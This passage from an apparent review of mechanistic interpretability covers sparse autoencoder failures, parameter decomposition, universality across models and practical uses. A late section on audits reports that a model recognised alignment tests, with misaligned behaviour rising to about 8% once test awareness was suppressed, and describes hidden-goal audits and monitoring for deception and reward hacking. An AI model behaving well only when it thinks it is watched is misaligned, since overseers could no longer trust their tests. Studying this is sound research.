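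One remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, so the "snake" latent can't substitute for the "S" latent. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but the autoencoder explained two percentage points less of the variance. However, the researcher imposes the general-to-specific hierarchy, so finding one in the dictionary doesn't show that the network has it.

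### Different seeds and sizes

If latents were the network's own features, two training runs should find the same ones. Leask and others (2025) trained two small dictionaries from different random starting weights. For 94% of the latents in one, the other had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That is far more than chance would produce, but two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45° apart.

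Training a sparse autoencoder with different random seeds can produce different latents because several sets of directions may describe the same activations almost equally well. For example, many pairs of directions span the same plane. Gerasimov and others (2026) found that the latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents were mostly rare and tied to surface details of the text, but the low-dimensional spaces they lay in did reappear. So a description of one unstable latent may not apply to the next run, even though both runs capture much the same information.

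Dictionary size is a more serious problem. Leask and others moved latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding the latents least like any in the smaller dictionary reduced its error by about 10% in total, so it had missed something. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own 2,304 latents for each direction. A latent for Siamese cats might break down into "cat" and "Thailand".

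The small dictionary was therefore incomplete, and many latents in the large one seem to be compounds. A dictionary that is too narrow can also merge features that tend to occur together. This is good evidence against treating a dictionary of any one size as the network's list of features. It's weaker evidence about what the right units are, because the second autoencoder was applied only to directions, and Leask and others didn't test whether the network uses the pieces separately.

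### What the dictionary leaves out

Making the dictionary larger reduces the unexplained part of the activations, but slowly. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and others (2025) fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained share of the variance is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. Even an infinite dictionary would leave almost 19%, although that figure extrapolates far beyond the measured sizes.

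Part of the residue comes from the sparsity penalty. If a feature with value $a$ is active alone and its latent, with activation $f$, writes in the right direction with length 1, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$. This is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature even when its direction is correct. Newer designs avoid this by limiting how many latents can be active, or by estimating a latent's size separately from deciding whether it is active. Other parts may be rare features that the dictionary missed, or information that doesn't suit a sparse description because it is present on nearly every token.

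The size of the residue doesn't necessarily reflect its importance to the network. In one case, an autoencoder devoted 593 latents to a cluster around a direction with high variance, while another, trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations, used only two. Changing activations along that direction after the first token hardly affected the output. But when Marks and others (2025) removed the residue from a model's residual stream, they severely disrupted the model.

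### Random controls

Nobody has the true list of a language model's features, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. The most common score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it is active, much as in the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL's neurons. A 2021 study of BERT gave early reason for caution. People found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron or direction for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences.

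Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores separated the two versions better in the smallest models. In a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

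Latents from an untrained network may have accurate descriptions because a word such as "snake" always enters the network as the same vector, which a latent can detect. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained networks, but the description score largely failed to reflect the difference.

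Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They started each decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting point at 0.8 or above throughout training. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
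| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject and checks whether the others stay the same. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

These directions are only partly random. A direction of length 1 can keep a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and still have a component of 0.6 along a perpendicular direction learned in training, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. It can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, like this model's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

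The stricter version, which keeps the decoder directions fixed during training, is a better test of whether learning them matters. It explained only 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing, well below the trained autoencoder. But in one comparison, both scored 0.70 at detecting concepts. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so the detection score is very weak evidence that the directions are right. The editing score is better evidence, but it was informative at only one of the three sites examined, because trained and constrained autoencoders both scored near 0.5 at the other two.

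Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder had 3,200 latents, one per feature. When all features were equally common, one design (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common.

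This is a hard test, because Vompa's theorem guarantees a linear readout of 20 features among 3,200, with an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, only at about 2,100 dimensions. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the directions could be recovered when the features were equally common, so the narrow space doesn't explain why the other designs missed them.

### What the results refute

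The random controls show that a dictionary can score highly without containing the network's features. Researchers had often assumed otherwise. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general. Absorption and the artificial data show a problem with the autoencoders themselves, because in those cases the autoencoder misses features that we know are there.

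Some of the scores are useful. Shi and colleagues cite a test on transformers trained on chess games, where researchers know the position of every piece. Autoencoders recovered 48% of the board properties by one measure, compared with 11% when the transformer had random weights. Simple probes reached 98%, so the autoencoders found real information but missed about half of what was available. Another test, which measures whether changing a few latents can control GPT-2's choice of indirect object, also distinguished trained autoencoders from ones with frozen random directions.

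None of these results count against superposition. Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into their artificial data, and most of the autoencoders still failed. In the absorption example, the two features are at right angles, so the method can also fail without superposition. The results on untrained networks are compatible with superposition too. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already contain many sparse, overlapping features, and that a random network largely preserves them.

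The successes aren't evidence for superposition either. An autoencoder with 34 million latents can return millions of directions from a layer with a few thousand dimensions, however many features the network has. The latents would be evidence only if they were separate features that the network uses, and the scores don't establish that.

### Circles and other curved shapes

Some of these failures might occur because features are not single directions. Engels and others (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A position on a circle needs two coordinates. If Monday is at the top and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, so the vertical coordinate alone can't distinguish them.

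A circle also shows why training an autoencoder might favor many latents over a few. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, could rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1, but most points would need two latents at once, with a total activity of up to 1.41. The autoencoder could instead space latents evenly around the circle and use only the nearest one for each point, with an activity of about 1. With 12 latents, the squared error is never more than 6.7% of the squared radius. With 24, it is at most 1.7%. Each increase in dictionary size improves the approximation, so the number of latents keeps growing with the dictionary, even though there is only one circle.

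In practice, sparse dictionaries seem to split a curved shape across many latents. Anthropic's 2025 study of how a model counts the characters in a line of text found that the count lies along a curve, which the dictionary cuts into pieces. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in which autoencoders used far more latents for a curved shape than the dimensions it occupied.

It is less clear what the network does with these shapes. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the plane that contains the circle had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. This is good evidence that the plane carries the answer, but not that the model calculates by rotation. GPT-2 small has clean circles too, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. A similar circle appears when a network squeezes twelve correlated one-dimensional features, one for each month,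 into fewer dimensions, so a circle might be a product of superposition.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun group the dictionary's latents into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of active latents. Latents within a block can be active together, so one block can represent a whole circle. On artificial data made from known curved shapes, the method recovered the shapes much better than an ordinary autoencoder did.

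They also re-examined InceptionV1's curve detectors. Individual neurons and autoencoder latents each respond to curves at particular angles, but a single block represented all the angles as one continuous space. The block also contained a component that repeats every 180°, which explains why some of the original neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve turned upside down. This is probably the method's clearest gain so far, since it accounts for an observation researchers had made years earlier.

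Fel and colleagues also claim that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. They gave each block 16 dimensions and calculated its stable rank, normally the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. A stable rank of 2 could mean two equally important dimensions, or one important dimension and 15 weak ones, each with about 7% as much variance. The method also looks for groups, so it may combine separate features that tend to occur together. It would help to run the method on artificial data that contain only one-dimensional features, and on language models, which their experiments didn't cover.

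### Decomposing the weights

Other researchers look for the network's parts in its weights. This avoids a problem with dictionaries of activations, where the connections between latents may not be the network's own. When features overlap, the apparent connection between two of them also includes contributions from others.

In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original. Each component should be simple, and only a few should matter on any one input. It recovered known mechanisms in toy networks but was expensive to run. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, made this cheaper by dividing each weight matrix into small pieces:

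$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads along one direction $v_c$ and writes along another, $u_c$. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on the current input, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent ($g = 1$) always stays, while an irrelevant one ($g = 0$) can take any strength. The network's output should remain the same either way.

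This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the decomposition contained three nearly identical subcomponents for cats, one for each of three breeds, and marked only one as important on a Siamese cat. If the other two were also active, the output could be three times too large. Autoencoders aren't tested this way, because their inactive latents stay at zero.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test harder by letting an adversary choose $r$ to do the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the nearly 10,000 subcomponents in use, about 205 mattered at each token position. Many had recognizable roles, such as one in an attention layer that responds to the word "it". Most subcomponents in the attention layers spanned several heads. In a separate comparison, the number of subcomponents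 in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available eightfold, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

This is the best evidence so far that a decomposition can avoid splitting, but a stable count isn't necessarily the right one. The decomposition also loses much of the model's performance. With only the subcomponents whose importance exceeded 0.5, the model did about as well as the original had 8% of the way through training. The method's advantage over transcoders in balancing accuracy and sparsity disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both for the same objective.

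The adversary's results are a bigger problem for the method. The adversary adjusted only parts that the method had marked as unimportant, yet after 20 search steps it could push the output to a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, so the output had little to do with the original. Some of those parts were therefore important by the method's own standard.

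Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. If a network computes in superposition, its inactive circuits each add a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. An adversary could remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, which would change the output even if the decomposition were correct. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves open how much damage a correct decomposition should allow. Researchers could run the same adversary on small transformers trained to contain a known mechanism, and measure how much it can change the output when the decomposition is correct.

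## Do the same features and circuits recur in other models?

A perfect account of one network's features would describe only that network. Universality, the third claim of *Zoom In*, is that similar features and circuits form in different models. Two models might share a feature, such as the presence of a curve in an image, a part, such as an attention head that copies repeated text, or an algorithm, meaning that they go through the same steps, perhaps with different parts.

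Evidence that two models share features doesn't establish that they share circuits. Both can represent names, for example, and still use different rules to choose between them. The answer also depends on whether the models differ in size, architecture or training data, or only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, so models that differ only in their seeds should be the easiest to match.

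### Curve detectors and induction heads

The original evidence came from image models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in the early layers of many of them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports that Olah's group also showed that the circuits behind these detectors were analogous. This is fairly persuasive for early vision, but it is weaker evidence about later layers, because nearly every picture contains curves, while later features depend more on the task.

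Comparing models neuron by neuron can also miss shared features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found directions for some curves that have no neuron of their own. If another model had a neuron for one of those curves, we might wrongly conclude that InceptionV1 lacked the feature.

In language models, the best-known example is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Silva" and later says "Marta" again. At the position of "Silva", a head in an earlier layer has recorded that the previous word was "Marta". When the model reaches the second "Marta", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Silva" as the next word. The rule works for any pair of words, so the name doesn't need to have appeared in training.

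Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for induction heads in the Pythia models. Earlier work had found that these heads form after about 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of every size. In most of the Pythia models they appeared soon after 2 billion, and the ability to do the Greater-Than task followed immediately. This is strong evidence that this type of component recurs across models. But the test identifies a head by what it does with repeated text, so the heads may also do other things. Copying also helps to predict almost any text, and the components behind rarer abilities may be less consistent across models.

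### The same steps with different heads

Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm for finding the indirect object stays the same as training continues. The roles of individual heads changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. The main successor head, a type that maps an item to the next in its sequence, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", stopped doing so late in training, just as another head began. The model's performance stayed roughly stable.

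To test the algorithm, they worked out this model's circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. They then measured how much each step mattered earlier in training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Suppose removing the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.8, and removing every earlier head's effect on them lowers it by 3.0. The score for that step is then 1.8 / 3.0, or 60%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

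This is the best evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the components that implement it change, but it has limits. With a score of 60%, routes that the account doesn't describe could still contribute substantially, and a test built around a known circuit is unlikely to reveal a different one. The Pythia models are also very similar, with the same architecture and training data. Even so, the smallest model's circuit lacked the duplicate token heads that the larger ones used. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may show a different pattern.

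### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12.

Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, so that $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. An ordinary clock face has $w = 2\pi/12$. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs' coordinates. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points:

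$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The table shows the midpoints for four pairs that add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock:

| Pair | Direction from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | 8 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | None | 0 |

All four midpoints are on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is always the centre. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

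The two algorithms also give a possible answer $c$ different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues could identify a Pizza network by checking whether its scores depended on the difference between the inputs. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the Pizza. When the researchers varied the strength of attention, the algorithm the networks tended to learn changed sharply at a point that depended on the network's width.

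Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in a circle. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have used slightly distorted circles, but some used a line or a more complicated curve.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. The networks do something similar, but less exactly. The neurons for each circle respond to a group of candidate answers, and the right answer stands out because it scores well on every circle.

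They proved that a few circles are enough, assuming that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. With $n$ numbers and $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every other by at least a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a lead of 10% and a probability of 90%, five frequencies are enough for 59 numbers and 11 for 59,000. In trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

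This description is specific enough to have led to a correct prediction, whereas a sufficiently vague one would make any two networks look alike. But it leaves out differences that matter. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it failed on inputs that were a particular distance apart, whereas a Clock network's errors didn't depend on the distance. To predict the errors, one would need to know which algorithm the network used.

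Two Pizza networks might also differ in how their MLPs work. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues established what the MLP computes by trying every input, which doesn't explain how the MLP computes it.

### Two accounts of the same network

Chughtai and colleagues studied a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In one task, the network receives two reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both. They concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the result with each possible answer.

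Several sets of matrices work, at least in part. The simplest uses a single number, +1 for a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Doing one odd reordering after another gives an even one, just as (−1) × (−1) = 1. This number narrows down the answer but can't determine it, so the network also needs larger matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues report that every network they examined used this algorithm, across seven tasks and two architectures. But which sets of matrices a network learned, and how many, varied with the random seed. They call this evidence for "weak" universality, in which models share general principles, and against "strong" universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

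In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five and six objects and found a different algorithm. In their account, many neurons help determine whether a particular object ends up in a particular position. For five objects there are 25 such yes-or-no questions, and the answers together identify any reordering. Both teams found neurons that track whether a reordering is even or odd, but they disagree about most of the other neurons.

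Researchers can't tell whether two networks share an algorithm until they know what one of them does. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues disagreed about this even for a network with a single hidden layer. Chughtai's team had supporting evidence from interventions. When they replaced the relevant neurons' activations with the matrix entries that their account predicted, the network's loss fell by 70%. If Stander's team is right, even a result like that doesn't rule out a rival explanation. The dispute continues. McCracken and colleagues say the claim that every network uses the matrix algorithm has been refuted, while *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still builds on that algorithm.

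### Matching neurons between training runs

Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 trained from five different seeds. For each neuron $i$ in one version, they found the neuron $j$ in each other version whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons and averaged the results:

$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

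Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in version $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best correlations average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with random mixtures, its excess is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they admit no threshold is principled.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (just over 1%) passed, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 small. The neurons that passed were usually easy to describe. For example, 18 of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it.

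These figures are low for models that differ only in their seeds, and they are evidence against a single catalogue of neurons that applies to every model. The models may still share features, though. If one model represents French text with a single neuron and another spreads it over three, none of the three may match the single neuron well enough to count. The models also had a similar overall layout. Past the halfway point of the layers, neurons that raise the scores of related tokens became more common, and near the end many more neurons lowered such scores instead. This pattern appeared with all five seeds and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

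### Similarity scores under superposition

Researchers can compare whole layers instead of matching individual neurons. One common method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Liu, Issa and colleagues proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) that superposition can make such similarity scores misleading.

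Suppose two networks store the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, but each uses its own random directions. With normally distributed directions, the expected similarity is approximately

$$\frac{m}{m + n + 1}$$

With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this score is about 0.09, even though the two networks represent the same features. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair has more features per dimension.

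*What, Where, and How* (2026) cites the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. But if larger models have more room for each feature, their similarity scores could rise even if smaller models already shared the same features.

Independent random directions are a worst case, because networks trained in similar ways may also arrange their features similarly. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of raw activations. In pretrained vision and language models, the latents were more alike than the activations. But *What, Where, and How* points out that there is no given match between the latents in one model's dictionary and those in another's. Dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds also differ, which adds error to these comparisons.

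### New prompts for the same task

A circuit may not even carry over to new prompts in the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with 32 variants of four tasks. The variants kept each task's rule but changed details such as the number of people in a sentence. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, circuits found on one variant were faithful on the other in fewer than half.

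Pairs of circuits that failed to transfer overlapped only slightly less than pairs that succeeded. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. For two circuits of 100 connections each, that is about 62 shared connections compared with 70. A large overlap between two circuits is therefore a poor guide to whether one can work in place of the other.

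Some of these failures may come from unreliable searches rather than different mechanisms, since a search can find a different circuit when researchers resample the prompts. Before applying a published circuit to another model, researchers should check that it works on other prompts in the original model.

### What can one model tell us about another?

Two reviews disagree about universality, the idea that the same features and circuits recur across models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* says that efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed without it, because each model could solve the same task in its own way. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most frontier models differ so much in their data and design that researchers should analyze each one individually instead of looking for universality.

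Types of parts, such as induction heads, recur widely across models, and the broad steps of an algorithm can recur in related models that do simple tasks. Particular neurons and heads usually don't recur, and some details of the algorithm differ. A finding in one model is therefore a good hypothesis about another, especially if the two have similar architectures and training data. It can save researchers a lot of searching, but they still have to repeat the interventions in the new model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to "transportability" in causal inference, the study of when a causal result from one setting also holds in another.

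The same type of attention head can have opposite effects on performance in different models. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the negative name movers lower the score of the right name. Tigges and colleagues found the same type of head in the Pythia models, but there it lowers the score of the wrong name. A researcher who relied on the GPT-2 result would expect removing these heads to help the Pythia models, when it would make them worse at the task.

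## Have the concepts proved useful in practice?

An account that holds for only one model is still worth having if it helps people detect or prevent something they care about. In 2025, several teams tested for this kind of usefulness by comparing interpretability methods with simple alternatives on tasks that anyone can score. These comparisons don't establish whether an account is true. Knowing which microbe causes a disease doesn't supply a cure, and sailors can navigate well by assuming that the sky turns around the Earth.

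### Detecting harmful requests

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a classifier using only a few latents to work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples.

Researchers trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts included an alarming request as part of an innocent task, such as counting the words in the request. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

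The score was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents fit them and also did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

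Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions did only 0.002 worse than one trained on the original activations when the test prompts were familiar, but 0.048 worse when they weren't.

The latents did expose a flaw in the data. A latent that responded to question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such clues, which probably helped the linear probes too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find similar flaws, and that adding latents to other classifiers did not consistently improve them.

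The linear probe that outperformed the autoencoder is itself a direction in activation space, so the result is evidence against the directions the autoencoder learned, not against directions in general. It is also little evidence for or against superposition. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, so they are no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won.

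### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a broader comparison, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and to steer the model, meaning to make it work the concept into its answers. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

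$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence and ignores the question therefore scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
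| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept for both tasks. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Prompting did even better at steering, and its lead grew with model size.

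Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions of the latents, which were generated automatically and tend to describe individual tokens rather than abstract ideas. Choosing latents with labelled examples made up most of the shortfall in detection but didn't improve steering. Counting words detected concepts about as well as the latents chosen this way. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered badly, so a direction that is useful for detecting a concept may not be useful for producing it.

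*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents using the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. This is good evidence that some latents control the topics in their labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose the latents that worked and took whatever topics those latents had, whereas someone who wants to steer a model usually has a topic in mind. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products.

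### Audits and system cards

The successes mostly involve questions that are hard to answer by prompting. In one audit, Marks and others trained a hidden goal into a model and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the things autoencoders are good for. For this use, a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis that researchers can check in other ways, so they don't need a circuit or a correct list of the model's features.

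Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest practical case. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the effects in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer audits.

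The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. So this success required a direction and an intervention, but not a circuit or a theory of superposition. As with any intervention, this one may have changed the model's behaviour for a reason other than the one proposed.

That risk is visible in the 2026 results. Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.6 using autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Only the attribution graphs describe circuits. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case the intervention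 disabled a safeguard that is normally active. thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

Anthropic has also used autoencoders to monitor training. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated process that sampled training transcripts and checked them for features related to deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Smith and colleagues' results suggest that linear probes might work as well or better for concepts that researchers can name in advance. If a latent labelled as guilt is active when a model breaks a rule, that doesn't show that anything like guilt influenced what the model did.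 Anthropic's researchers used gradients to estimate which features mattered causally, which helps, but a gradient can't show that a feature's label is right.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which outputs change with inputs. The lens averages an activation's causal effect on later outputs over many contexts to find which concepts the model is ready to put into words (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these representations in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and reason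 with.

The lens could help find things a model is ready to say but doesn't. It relies on a causal measurement but doesn't require a circuit, and it could be useful even if the comparison with consciousness is wrong. Because it detects what the model could verbalize, it would presumably miss computation that doesn't correspond to any words.

Circuit research has had some practical use in designing new models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. However, the designers needed to know only what induction heads do, not the full circuit of any particular model.

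### The case against reduction

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field's disappointing record was predictable because neural networks are complex systems, in which many weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part explains. Similarly, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

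Critics also argue that any summary short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of a model's behaviour. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller. They say a summary leaves out rare cases first, and many of the dangers are in those cases.

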